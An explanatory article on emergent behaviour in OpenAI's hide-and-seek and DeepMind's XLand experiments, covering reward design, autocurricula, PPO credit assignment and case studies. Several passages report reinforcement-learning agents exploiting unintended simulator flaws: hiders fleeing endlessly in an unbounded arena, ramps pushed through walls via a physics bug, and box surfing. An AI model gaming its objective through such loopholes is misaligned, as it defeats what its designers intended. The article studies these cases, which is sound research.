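# Emergent tool use, experimentation and cooperation in OpenAI's hide-and-seek and DeepMind's XLand

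## What were the two experiments, and what is an emergent behaviour?

Hide-and-seek and XLand are simulated worlds in which two AI companies trained software players by trial and error, and the players began doing things nobody had programmed. OpenAI published its hide-and-seek results in 2019, and DeepMind, a London laboratory, followed with XLand in 2021. OpenAI's players only had to stay out of sight or keep the other team in view, but the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. DeepMind's players practised on a vast number of generated games and then faced new ones. Some of them moved objects around until an unfamiliar goal was met, and in one test world they used a slab as a ramp. Copies of the same player also cooperated more with one another as training went on.

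Both teams called such behaviour emergent. Whether the word fits depends on what the scoring rules rewarded, what the researchers had built into the worlds, and what they expected to see.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Both experiments use reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a program on the consequences of its own actions. The program, called the *agent*, observes a world and chooses actions in it. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers (1.6 million in OpenAI's standard model). After each action, the simulation uses a formula the researchers fixed in advance to compute a number called the *reward*. Training adjusts the network's numbers to make the total reward over an *episode*, one game from start to finish, as large as possible.

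Reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. A hider that fetches a box at the start of a game gains nothing until a seeker comes looking. Learning algorithms bridge the gap with a *value function*, a network's estimate of the reward still to come from the present situation. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the same contrast: reward measures performance now, value measures it over the long run. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the value at step $t$ is the expected size of

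$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so a policy that gets there sooner comes out slightly ahead.

The agent starts by acting more or less at random. When an action leads to more reward than the value function predicted, the algorithm changes the policy to make that action more probable in similar situations. When it leads to less, the algorithm makes the action less probable. The algorithm also uses the same experience to correct the value function's predictions. Nobody shows the agent a good move. Unplanned behaviour can appear because the reward specifies which outcomes count but not how to reach them.

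### The rules of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game of hide-and-seek in a physics simulator, in which a team of one to three hiders plays against a team of one to three seekers. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated, two movable ramps, and randomly arranged fixed walls and rooms.

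An agent can move, grab and lock at the same time. It can push itself in any direction along the floor and turn. It can grab the nearest object, which stays attached until the agent lets go. It can also lock an object in place, and then only its own team can unlock it. Grabbing and locking work only on objects close by and in front of the agent. The policy receives the positions, velocities and sizes of objects and the positions and velocities of other agents, rather than camera images. It receives these only for objects and agents in the agent's line of sight and within a 135-degree cone ahead of it. Thirty range sensors around the agent's body measure the distance to the nearest surfaces.

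An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 (40%) form the *preparation phase*, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider earns +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square earns −10. If all the hiders stay out of sight for all 144 steps, each earns 144 points before discounting.

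That is the entire scoring rule. It includes nothing about boxes, ramps, locking or building, and Baker and colleagues stressed that agents had no explicit incentive to touch the objects.

In the reported runs, hiders and seekers shared the parameters of a single network, but each agent acted on its own observations and memory. Separate networks for each agent also worked, but needed more games. During training, the value function received information about the whole arena, including whatever walls hid from the agent. The policy, which alone chooses the actions, never received this information. The scale was large for the time. Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told Thor Benson of the online magazine Inverse (2019) that the run took five days, with about 4,000 games in parallel. The run totalled nearly 500 million games.

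### The rules of XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) wanted agents that could cope with games they had never played, so they built a generator of games. Each task in XLand combines a world, a game and a set of *co-players*, the other players in the world, each with its own policy.

The world is a landscape of tiles at different heights, with ramps between some of the levels. It contains loose objects that players can carry, in four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab) and three colours. There are at most three players, each with one gadget. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for 5 seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for 3 seconds, after which it reappears where it began the episode.

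The game gives each player a goal. Goals consist of *predicates*, true-or-false relations such as "the purple cube is near the black cube". There are four basic relations (near, on, seeing and holding) and their negations, which make about 200 predicates once the generator applies them to particular objects, players and floors. A goal lists one or more options, and each option is a set of predicates that must all hold at the same moment. In symbols, the reward at each step is

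$$r = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is 1 if predicate $j$ of option $i$ holds and 0 if it does not. The minimum equals 1 only when every predicate in an option holds, and the maximum equals 1 as soon as any one option is complete. An episode runs for 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so a player can collect at most 900 points before discounting.

Hide-and-seek is easy to write in this language. The seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen by the seeker. Most XLand games have no familiar name. Stooke and colleagues calculated that three options of three predicates each allow more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games.

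A player sees the world through a first-person camera, has some sense of whether it is holding something, and can read its own goal. It cannot read the other players' goals, and it never sees its reward. Not seeing the reward matters for the reports of experimentation, because an agent that has put three cubes in the right order has to recognise success from what the camera shows. The training algorithm did use the reward. Its value function also took the previous step's reward as an extra input, because Stooke and colleagues found that this sped up learning.

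According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent of the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million distinct tasks. DeepMind then tested the agents on tasks kept out of training, including 42 written by hand. Some of these were *probe tasks*, each built to test for one behaviour. An agent's network does not change during a two-minute test, so the agent works things out using the memory it carries from one step to the next.

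OpenAI's team watched agents gradually learn to build forts over millions of training games, whereas DeepMind's team mostly described what trained agents did in situations that were new to them.

### Autocurricula

A simple reward does not explain why behaviour should keep getting more elaborate. To explain that, Baker and colleagues used an idea from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). If someone alone at a Go board tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones, the best solution is to line the edge of the board. Once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If an opponent with white stones joins, the board and the aim stay the same, but the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

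In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges to improve learning. An *autocurriculum* is a sequence that the learners create for one another. Each time one side improves, the other side's old solution stops working, and that side faces a new problem that no researcher had to write. Leibo and colleagues were concerned that researchers were putting a great deal of labour into inventing new environments, and thought competing agents might supply the novelty instead.

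An autocurriculum usually starts with *self-play*, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. A copy is always an opponent of about the right strength, and an agent that learns to exploit its own mistakes then has to correct them. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program reached the level of strong human players through self-play in the 1990s.

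Hide-and-seek fits this description closely, with one network on both sides and no one adjusting the difficulty. XLand fits it less well, falling somewhere between an autocurriculum and an ordinary curriculum. Its agents trained against the best players of earlier generations, which counts as self-play under Zhang and colleagues' definition. But they also trained on tasks chosen by an automatic filter, which kept a task only if the agent seldom scored highly on it, reliably beat a player making random moves, and could not have got by on random moves alone. Stooke and colleagues wrote those criteria, though an automatic search then tuned the thresholds.

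Competition also doesn't always produce steady improvement. Leibo and colleagues gave the example of rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy loses to another in a cycle. Agents can get stuck in similar cycles in more complex games if they forget how to beat old strategies, because tactics abandoned long ago start to work again.

Karl Sims had produced an arms race of this kind in 1994, long before the term existed. His video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows block-bodied animals bred in simulation, some of them to compete for control of a green cube. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube, and the one with more control over it after eight simulated seconds won. Winners had more offspring, with random changes to their bodies and nervous systems. Some lineages evolved to shove the opponent away, and others to sit on the cube. In some runs the lead changed many times as the creatures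 evolved counters to each other's strategies, while in others one side stayed ahead throughout. Sims used simulated evolution rather than reinforcement learning, but the creatures were under the same sort of pressure. The video also includes outtakes in which they found unexpected ways to cheat.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

People who call a behaviour emergent may mean that it was *unrewarded* (training produced it although the reward function has no term for it), *undesigned* (nobody shaped the world or the training to bring it about) or *unforeseen*. Anyone can check the first claim by reading the reward function, but the second requires examining every choice the builders made, and the third requires some record of what they expected.

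Researchers disagreed about whether emergence requires surprise long before either experiment. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test with surprise as one of its conditions, under which an observer who fully understands a system's rules must still find the link between those rules and the resulting behaviour non-obvious. They admitted that the verdict then depends on the observer. Simulated birds that flock by following three steering rules would have passed the test in 1987, but arguably not once the technique had become routine in computer graphics. The roboticist Luc Steels had offered a definition without surprise. He considered a behaviour emergent if describing it takes concepts that aren't needed to describe the parts. For example, a robot that avoids obstacles and seeks walls will follow walls, although nothing in it represents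 "following a wall". Steels counted this as emergent, but Ronald and colleagues did not, because anyone who knew the two rules could have predicted it.

Fort building shows why it helps to keep the meanings separate. It was unrewarded, since the score depends only on who can see whom, but it is hard to call it undesigned. OpenAI filled the arena with boxes that agents could drag and lock, made sure that several were long enough to serve as walls, and gave the hiders 96 undisturbed steps, partly so that they could change their surroundings. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the team had also foreseen forts, and none of the first four strategies surprised it.

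Box surfing, by contrast, meets all three conditions. A seeker climbs onto a box, grips it and rides it to the hiders' fort. This works because the simulator lets agents propel themselves even when their feet are off the ground, an unintended side effect of the movement rule. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it. Most of the evidence about what the team expected is recollection after the event, which is weaker than predictions written down beforehand. But the team also says that the forts did not surprise them, which makes their surprise at box surfing easier to believe.

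A behaviour can also fail to emerge even when the game is designed to encourage it. In one variant, hiders had to protect food from seekers, and Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build one large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes.

The XLand behaviours are harder to classify. No goal in the ramp test mentions a ramp; the agent only has to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor. The world generator also never produced a training world with that kind of inaccessible floor. Yet DeepMind wrote the test by hand and had "tool use" on its list of tasks, so someone must have thought it possible. The early generations of agents also trained under self reward-play, an objective that rewards an agent for achieving its goal and then for undoing it. That gives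 them a reason to interfere with objects, so it is hard to claim that their experimentation was undesigned.

### What the teams claimed

OpenAI's main claim was that competition under a simple rule had led agents through six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy. The company wrote in its announcement that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies. Baker and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and doubted that this game would yield a seventh round. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in the work after AI's successes in the video games Dota and StarCraft. In the same article, Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such projects were meant to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of humans and higher animals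 to solve unfamiliar problems.

DeepMind wanted an agent that could solve new problems. Stooke and colleagues claimed that their final agent scored in every test task that a human could solve, out of a set of more than 11,000. A single rewarded step counts as scoring, so it is easy to score in any one task but harder to score in all of them. They also claimed to have found experimentation, simple tool use and cooperation, but they described these behaviours with some caution. They wrote of "glimpses" of tool use, and conceded that the behaviours often looked accidental, even though they occurred consistently.

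## How did hide-and-seek agents come to build forts, move ramps and lock boxes?

The rules of hide-and-seek stayed the same for nearly 500 million games, and only each team's opponent changed. Baker and colleagues divided the training into six stages according to the newest strategy in play.

| Stage | Team that changed | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | from the start |
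| Fort building | hiders | about 25 million |
| Ramp use | seekers | about 100 million |
| Ramp defence | hiders | about 110 million |
| Box surfing | seekers | about 380 million |
| Surf defence | hiders | about 458 million |

The figure for surf defence comes from Quanta Magazine, which puts the start of box surfing at almost 390 million games, a little later than the paper does. All the numbers are approximate because new strategies spread gradually.

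### Chasing and the first forts

Some of an untrained agent's random movements happen to take a hider out of a seeker's view or keep a hider in it. Because the game scores the agents at every step, the training algorithm can reinforce useful movements from the beginning. In this way, seekers learned to chase hiders, who learned to run away.

Running is a poor defence in a closed arena. The whole team is penalised if any hider is seen, so a team of three has to keep every member out of sight of up to three seekers. As the seekers got better at chasing, running helped less, and hiders had more to gain from anything that blocked the seekers' view.

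The earliest versions of the game, however, had no boundary around the arena, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about machine learning systems that surprised their makers. The hiders learned to hold a wall in front of them and back away from the seekers for ever, so they always won. OpenAI's team stopped this by enclosing the arena and penalising agents that strayed too far outside it. Without those changes there might have been no second stage, since a team with an unbeatable strategy is under no pressure to find another.

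After about 25 million games in the enclosed arena, the hiders had begun to build forts during the preparation phase by dragging boxes together or against the fixed walls and locking them in place. Where the arena had a room, they could wedge boxes into its openings and stay inside. When there were several hiders, they often divided the work.

Locking a box matters as much as placing it, because a seeker can drag a loose box out of a doorway but cannot unlock one that the hiders have locked.

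Hiders can also work up to a good fort gradually, because the game scores each step separately and even a bad fort can earn points. If one badly placed box holds up the seekers for 20 steps, the hiders gain 20 points instead of losing 20, a difference of 40. This probably helps explain why fort building came so early, even though it takes several coordinated actions.

A finished fort made chasing useless for the seekers, who could circle it for all 144 scored steps and lose a point at each one.

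### Ramps

The seekers needed another 75 million games to find a way in. They learned to push a ramp to the edge of the fort, climb it and drop down on the other side. The agents have no jumping action, so they drive up the slope and their momentum carries them over the edge.

Seekers had a harder discovery to make than hiders. A seeker earns points only once it is high enough to see over the fort wall, so it must first find a ramp, grip it, move it across the arena, let go and climb. It earns nothing for moving the ramp halfway or placing it against the fort at the wrong angle. The seeker also has to complete the whole sequence in the time left after the preparation phase, which the hiders have to themselves.

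The hiders responded within about 10 million games by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase and locking them there. They had to do both, because the seekers could still use a ramp locked beside the fort and could bring back an unlocked one from the edge. Quanta Magazine's pictures show another solution, in which the hiders pull the ramps into the fort with them.

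The hiders learned this defence quickly, probably because it required few new skills. They had been gripping, dragging and locking boxes for 85 million games, and now they had a reason to do the same to ramps. They had less time to spare, though, because they had to deal with the ramps and build the fort in the same 96 steps.

Some hiders removed ramps from the game altogether instead of locking them. Dharna and colleagues describe how these hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at exactly the right angle, so that it slipped through the wall because of a bug in the simulated physics. This serves the same purpose as locking the ramp and earns the same reward.

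### Box surfing

No new stage appeared for about 270 million games after that, well over twice as long as the first four stages took together. The team assumed that the agents had run out of strategies, but then the seekers began to enter forts again.

The seekers could still use the locked ramps, because locking a ramp stops it from moving but any agent can still climb it. They learned to drag a box to a locked ramp at the edge of the arena, climb the ramp and step onto the box, which was too high to climb without a ramp. Then they gripped the box they were standing on and rode it to the hiders' shelter, where they could look down over the wall.

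This would not work in real life. If a person stands on a crate and tries to push forward with their legs, their feet push the crate backward just as hard. Both forces act within the pair, so they cancel and the pair goes nowhere. In hide-and-seek, an agent's movement action applies a force directly to its own body without pushing against anything else, even when the agent isn't touching the ground.

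*Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the software OpenAI released with the paper, adds grabbing and locking to the physics simulator as game mechanics. While an agent grips an object, the program welds the two together at their current distance and angle. An agent on the floor can therefore drag a box by gripping it and moving. An agent on top of the box can do the same, because the program doesn't check where the agent is standing.

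The seekers were combining two simple rules that each made sense alone. Self-propulsion lets a round body move in any direction, and the weld lets it carry things without hands.

The number of steps in box surfing helps explain why seekers took so long to learn it. A seeker has to fetch a box, move it away from the hiders to a distant ramp, climb the ramp, cross onto the box, grip it and ride back, losing a point at nearly every timestep until it arrives. A random mistake at any point spoils the attempt. Seekers also had no use for this detour while they could still use ramps near the fort, so the hiders first had to block that easier route.

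### Surf defence, and a score that kept falling

The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter. An agent standing on a locked box cannot move it. The hiders can still use the boxes because a team can undo its own locks.

The difficulty is that hiders have only 96 steps to deal with the nine boxes and two ramps in a full arena. A hider working alone has fewer than nine steps for each object, including the time it takes to reach it. Three hiders have about 26 steps per object between them.

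Baker and colleagues report that the hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered the surf defence, although a working defence might be expected to raise it. They think this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time before they have locked everything.

The hiders' score could fall even as their defence improved, because it also depended on the seekers, who were still learning. Suppose that at first seekers try to surf in one game out of ten and always succeed. The hiders then lose one game in ten to surfing. Later the seekers try it in six games out of ten, but the hiders have learned to lock the boxes, which stops the surfing half the time. The hiders now lose three games in ten to surfing, which is more than before but half of what they would lose without the defence.

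At every stage, each point a hider gains is a point a seeker loses, so if both teams improve at the same rate, neither team's average reward changes. In a single-player game, a rising reward is a reasonable sign that the agent is learning. In hide-and-seek, as OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* points out, a flat reward may mean that both sides have stopped learning or that both are learning fast. Researchers have to look at what the agents are doing with the objects to tell which.

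### The training method

OpenAI trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, on the infrastructure it had already built for its Dota 2 players and its robot hand. In each round of training, the agents play many games with the current policy. PPO then makes each action more or less probable according to its *advantage*, an estimate of how much better or worse the outcome was than the value function's prediction.

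A lucky game can make a bad action look good, so PPO limits how far it follows the evidence from any one batch of games. It adjusts the network to increase the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage of the action at step $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the probability the new policy gives to that action divided by the probability the old policy gave it. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, making it more probable still adds nothing to the formula, and the algorithm has to wait for fresh games.

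The policy network must handle a varying number of objects, since one game may have three boxes and the next nine. It uses *attention*, as language models do, but applies it to objects instead of words. The network first turns each visible box, ramp and agent into a list of numbers, using the same weights for every box. Attention then updates each list with information from the others, in learned proportions, so the list for one box can also reflect a nearby box that blocks a doorway. The network averages the results, which lets it handle any number of objects in any order. A memory component carries information from step to step, so an agent can still take into account a ramp that has gone out of view. The network has separate outputs for moving, gripping and locking.

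With this design, whatever the network learns about one box applies immediately to all the others. Sharing one network between hiders and seekers may have a similar benefit, because both roles involve gripping and dragging, which a shared network has to learn only once. This would fit the finding that separate networks reached the same six stages but needed more games.

The training also depended on very large batches of play, which the algorithm averages over before each adjustment. Mei, Fu and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, estimated in *SRL* (2023) that each batch needed about 320,000 steps of play. OpenAI's runs with the smallest batches never reached ramp defence in the games allotted to them, probably because the results of individual games are noisy. Whether a hider wins depends on the layout, its teammates and up to three seekers, so the effect of one well-placed box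 only shows up in the average of a great many games.

### Learning an action that earns nothing

The hiders do nearly all their building in the preparation phase, when they earn no reward. The algorithm must somehow connect a box placed in a doorway at step 1 with rewards that start at step 97.

The reward for hiding is large enough to encourage fort-building. A fort that holds for the rest of the game earns each hider +144, whereas each hider gets −144 if the seekers can see at least one hider throughout. This 288-point difference is the largest that the hiding rule allows.

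Discounting takes away some of this, but not much. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.998, so a reward 96 steps in the future keeps

$$0.998^{96} \approx 0.83$$

or about 83% of its weight. Added up over all the scored steps, the +144 is worth about 103 from the point of view of the first step. That is plenty of incentive.

The trouble lies in how the algorithm estimates advantages. It starts from the surprise at each step, which is the difference between what the value function $V$ predicted and what it predicts one step later, with any reward that arrived in between:

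$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$. The advantage of an action is the sum of the surprises that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The new factor $\lambda$ was 0.95. It looks harmless, but over 96 steps it is severe:

$$(0.998 \times 0.95)^{96} \approx 0.006$$

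A surprise 96 steps after an action keeps about 0.6% of its weight. If the value function predicted zero in every situation, the first action of the game would get credit for about 0.12 of the 144 points that a perfect fort earns. The sum extends at most 160 steps ahead, so nothing in the last 80 steps counts directly toward the credit for an action at the start.

This is worth accepting because $\lambda = 1$ would let through not only the full 83% but also the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. Up to six agents act at each of those 96 steps, and the algorithm would attribute the consequences of all their actions to the first one. A lower $\lambda$ removes most of that noise but makes the algorithm rely on the value function.

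The value function therefore has to link actions in the preparation phase to later rewards, and it learns to do so backwards from the end of that phase. Prediction is easy at step 97, because hiders behind locked boxes start to earn points at once and exposed hiders soon start to lose them. After enough games, the network predicts a high score for the first situation and a low one for the second. A doorway that is closed at step 90 is almost always still closed at step 97, because locked boxes do not move and the seekers cannot yet interfere. The algorithm corrects each prediction towards what comes after it, so the high prediction spreads back to step 90, then to step 80, and eventually to any moment when the doorway is closed.

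Once this has happened, the hider no longer has to wait for its reward, as far as the algorithm is concerned. Suppose the value function predicts −60 while the doorway is open and +40 as soon as a locked box fills it. The action that closes it then produces an immediate surprise of

$$0 + 0.998 \times 40 - (-60) \approx 100$$

although the reward at that step is zero. This surprise counts in full towards the action that caused it. An action 15 steps earlier, such as gripping the box on the other side of the room, still receives about 45% of it. The value function can then learn that a hider with a box in its grip and an open doorway nearby is also in a promising situation, which takes the credit back further still. (The predictions of −60 and +40 are invented for the example. The discount and the other settings are those of the experiment.)

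It helps that the value function, unlike the policy, has information about the whole arena. It can account for a ramp locked in a far corner even when no agent is looking that way.

This also shows concretely how one team's strategy puts "pressure" on the other. Before the seekers could use ramps, a loose ramp near the fort made no difference to the hiders' future score, so the value function did not treat it as a bad sign and a hider got no credit for locking it. When seekers began to climb in, games with a loose ramp started to end worse for the hiders than games without one. The hiders' predicted score then fell whenever a ramp lay within reach, and dragging it away raised the prediction. The seekers' new behavior had changed which actions increased the hiders' reward under the same formula.

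### How many games it takes

Adding the counts of 25, 75 and 10 million games, ramp defence appears after about 110 million. Baker and colleagues report a more exact figure of 132.3 million games for their default model to reach the same stage. That is 20% more, which suggests the round numbers are only rough. At 240 steps a game, the default model's training came to 31.7 billion steps. It took 34 hours, at an average of more than a thousand games per second.

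Even the exact figure depends as much on the computing system as on the game. Mei and colleagues used the same rules, network and settings with their own training software. Their agents went through the first four stages in the same order but reached ramp defence up to five times faster in wall-clock time. This was partly because the software ran faster, but the agents also needed less play, which Mei and colleagues attribute to delays and out-of-date games interfering less with learning.

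The agents spent much of this practice learning things that a person already knows before playing. Their networks started with random numbers, so they had to learn from their scores alone that boxes block the view, walls stop movement and slopes lead upward.

*AgentGarten* (2026) gives some idea of how much difference prior knowledge makes. Its agents were built on a model already trained on web-scale data. They played hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, taking turns, and saw the arena only through a first-person picture that a neural network drew from the simulator's geometry. They acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviewed its programs and what it had seen, then wrote notes for the next round.

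The hiders were building shelters out of panels by the fourth round, after at most 20 games, and the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by the tenth, after at most 50. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, the same behaviors took 25 million and 100 million games. *AgentGarten* rightly warns against treating the ratio as a measure of efficiency, because its agents, unlike OpenAI's, started with concepts of shelter and ramp. Their training data may well have included descriptions of OpenAI's experiment, too. They still had to learn how to put the ideas into practice. In one game, a seeker climbed its ramp, jumped and fell short of the wall, then moved the ramp closer and tried again.

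## What did XLand agents do when they did not know the solution?

An XLand agent facing an unfamiliar test task has a single two-minute episode to find a solution, whereas hide-and-seek agents had millions of games to find each new strategy. Stooke and colleagues described three episodes to show how a trained agent copes. In the first, the agent switches from one way of meeting its goal to another. In the second, it turns a slab into a ramp, and in the third, it rearranges three cubes until they satisfy a rule. The researchers picked these episodes because the behaviour interested them, and they did not report how many others they had looked at.

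They also plotted the agent's value estimate, the network's running prediction of the reward still to come. A little arithmetic makes those plots easier to interpret. XLand runs at 7.5 steps a second, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent will meet its goal $n$ steps from now and keep it met, the discounted reward is

$$0.99^n + 0.99^{n+1} + \dots \approx 100 \times 0.99^n$$

So an agent that has already met its goal should predict close to 100, provided plenty of the episode remains. The prediction is about 47 if success is 10 seconds away and about 5 if it is 40 seconds away. A jump in the prediction means the network has started to predict reward sooner or with more confidence.

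### Switching between options

The goal in the first episode has three options, but only two play a part in what happens. The agent can put a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. At the start, it can see the pyramid and the orange floor, but not the sphere, which is behind it.

The agent grabs the pyramid and looks for a way to the orange floor. At this point, its value estimate for the whole goal is closest to its estimate for the floor option. About 2.5 seconds in, after fewer than 20 steps, the yellow sphere comes into view. The agent's estimate for the sphere option rises sharply, and its estimate for the whole goal rises with it. The agent then carries the pyramid to the sphere and stays there with both objects in view.

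Discounting explains why a glimpse can matter so much. Suppose the agent needs 12 seconds to reach the orange floor but only 4 to reach the sphere. By the formula above, the floor option is worth about 40 and the sphere option about 74. (The distances are invented for the example.)

DeepMind had built part of this behaviour into the network. The network updates its memory from the camera image without reference to the goal. It then consults that memory several times, once for the whole goal and once for each option alone, and estimates how much reward would follow in each case. If an option's estimate exceeds the estimate for the whole goal, the network shifts its internal state towards the state for that option, and the agent acts more as if that option were its only goal. The design rests on a simple fact about goals with alternatives:

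$$V^*(g) \ge \max_i V^*(g_i)$$

Here $V^*(g)$ is the most reward that any policy could expect under goal $g$, and $g_i$ is option $i$ on its own. Adding an option can't lower this maximum, because a policy that ignores the new option still gets at least as much reward as before. Training penalises value estimates that break this rule, and the trained agent's estimates satisfy it about 90% of the time.

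The network had to learn the value of each option in a given scene, which the designers did not supply. It had to learn, for instance, that a nearby sphere can be a better option than a floor with no obvious way up to it. Comparing options this way is the learned part of the episode, and it is more modest than "the agent changed its mind" might suggest.

*Building agents that know how to experiment* (2021), an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, took the episode to show a "robust option evaluation capability". One episode can't show robustness, and a hand-written test based on rock-paper-scissors had more mixed results. In that test, a player scores by holding a coloured sphere, unless the opponent holds the same colour or the colour that beats it. The opponent always goes for yellow, which beats black, so purple is the safe choice. An agent from the fourth generation tended to pick up a sphere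 at random and scored nothing when it picked black. The fifth-generation agent did better because it took the yellow sphere from the opponent and kept it. Neither agent deliberately went for purple, which would have scored without a struggle.

Stooke and colleagues also ran a larger test of whether agents can switch goals. In 500 simple tasks, they replaced the agent's goal after one minute, which never happened in training, and gave it two minutes to pursue the new one. The agent scored almost exactly as well as a copy whose memory they had wiped at the moment of the change. This supports the claim that agents can switch, because the old goal did not interfere with the new one. But remembering the world's layout from the first minute apparently gave the agent no advantage either. The tasks may have been too easy for remembering the layout to help, since each goal was a single predicate.

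### A slab becomes a ramp

In the second episode, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, and no ramp leads up to it. It first moves around a red block, as if looking for a ramp. Then it starts throwing objects about.

Around 5 seconds in, a slab the agent has thrown comes to rest partly on the upper floor, and the agent freezes it in place with its gadget. A moment later the agent is facing the pyramid, with the frozen slab leading up to it like a ramp, and the agent's value estimate rises rapidly. The agent moves onto the slab and reaches the pyramid. It has to be quick because a freeze lasts only 5 seconds, or about 37 steps.

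Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing and do not choose between them. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have learned a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when nothing it could see led to reward. They describe the second behavior as increasing the "entropy", or disorder, of the environment.

The explanations predict different behaviour. An agent looking for a hidden ramp should mostly move objects large enough to cover one, look at the floor it has just uncovered, and leave alone anything it has already moved. An agent that is only moving objects around should throw whatever is closest, sometimes the same object twice, and need not look at where the object was. Anyone with a few hundred recordings could count how often each behaviour occurs.

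Under both explanations, the slab landed where it did by luck, and the agent wasn't trying to make a ramp when it threw it. Any skill lies in what the agent did next. This is a much weaker claim than "the agent built a ramp", but it is still substantive, because many agents would have carried on throwing things.

One episode isn't enough to tell how much skill the rest of it required. The agent seems to have frozen the slab because of where it was, but an agent that fires its gadget at every object it drops would also sometimes freeze a slab in a useful place. To distinguish the two, we would need to know how often the agent froze slabs that had landed somewhere useless.

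The jump in the value estimate is also ambiguous. It came when both the frozen slab and the pyramid were in view. Stooke and colleagues think it suggests that the agent "understands that it has found a solution". But in nearly all of its training, an agent with its target straight ahead was about to earn reward, so seeing the pyramid might have raised the estimate even without the slab. A fair comparison would show the network the same view with the slab lying flat on the lower floor. If the estimate stayed low, the slab's position must have helped raise it in the original view.

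XLand's goals refer to cubes, spheres and pyramids but never to slabs, so the agent can't have thrown the slab out of a habit of putting slabs where goals require them. In training, moving a slab was useful only for its effect on other things, such as blocking a path or a view.

DeepMind published other clips of the same agents reaching the same pyramid in different ways, some by lifting a purple cube. These clips make it unlikely that the success with the slab was a one-off. However, they show only successes, and nobody can calculate a success rate without the number of attempts. DeepMind also reported that agents used objects to block another player's view and to retrieve other objects. But the agents failed several other tasks that required climbing on objects or bridging a gap.

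### Three cubes in a line

The third episode gives the agent a puzzle. It is in a large open room with almost nothing within reach except a black, a yellow and a purple cube. Its goal has one option with three predicates:

$$\text{near}(\text{purple}, \text{black}) \;\wedge\; \text{near}(\text{purple}, \text{yellow}) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{near}(\text{black}, \text{yellow})$$

In XLand, two objects are near each other if the gap between them is at most a metre. The solution is to have the three objects in a row with the purple cube in the middle, so that it is near both of the others but they are not near each other.

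A person can solve this on paper in a few seconds. The three predicates have eight possible combinations of true and false, and exactly one meets the goal, so a random guess would be right one time in eight.

The agent can't set truth values, though. It has to move cubes, and very few positions of the cubes meet the goal. Suppose the room is 10 metres square and treat the cubes as points. If the black cube lands at random, the chance that it falls within a metre of the purple one is about $\pi/100$, or 3%, and the same goes for the yellow cube. Both have to land there, and they must also be more than a metre apart. For two random points in a circle, the chance of being further apart than the circle's radius is $3\sqrt{3}/4\pi$, or about 41%. Altogether that gives

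$$\left(\frac{\pi}{100}\right)^2 \times 0.41 \approx 0.0004$$

or one arrangement in 2,500. The size of the room is a guess, but it shows what Stooke and colleagues mean when they call the puzzle simple as logic and very hard as exploration.

The agent first brings the cubes together. At about 10 seconds it turns its camera on them, when the yellow and black cubes are still too close to each other. It moves them around and looks again, repeating this several times over the next few dozen seconds. At about 50 seconds the cubes happen to be in an arrangement that meets the goal. The agent looks at them once more and then leaves them alone.

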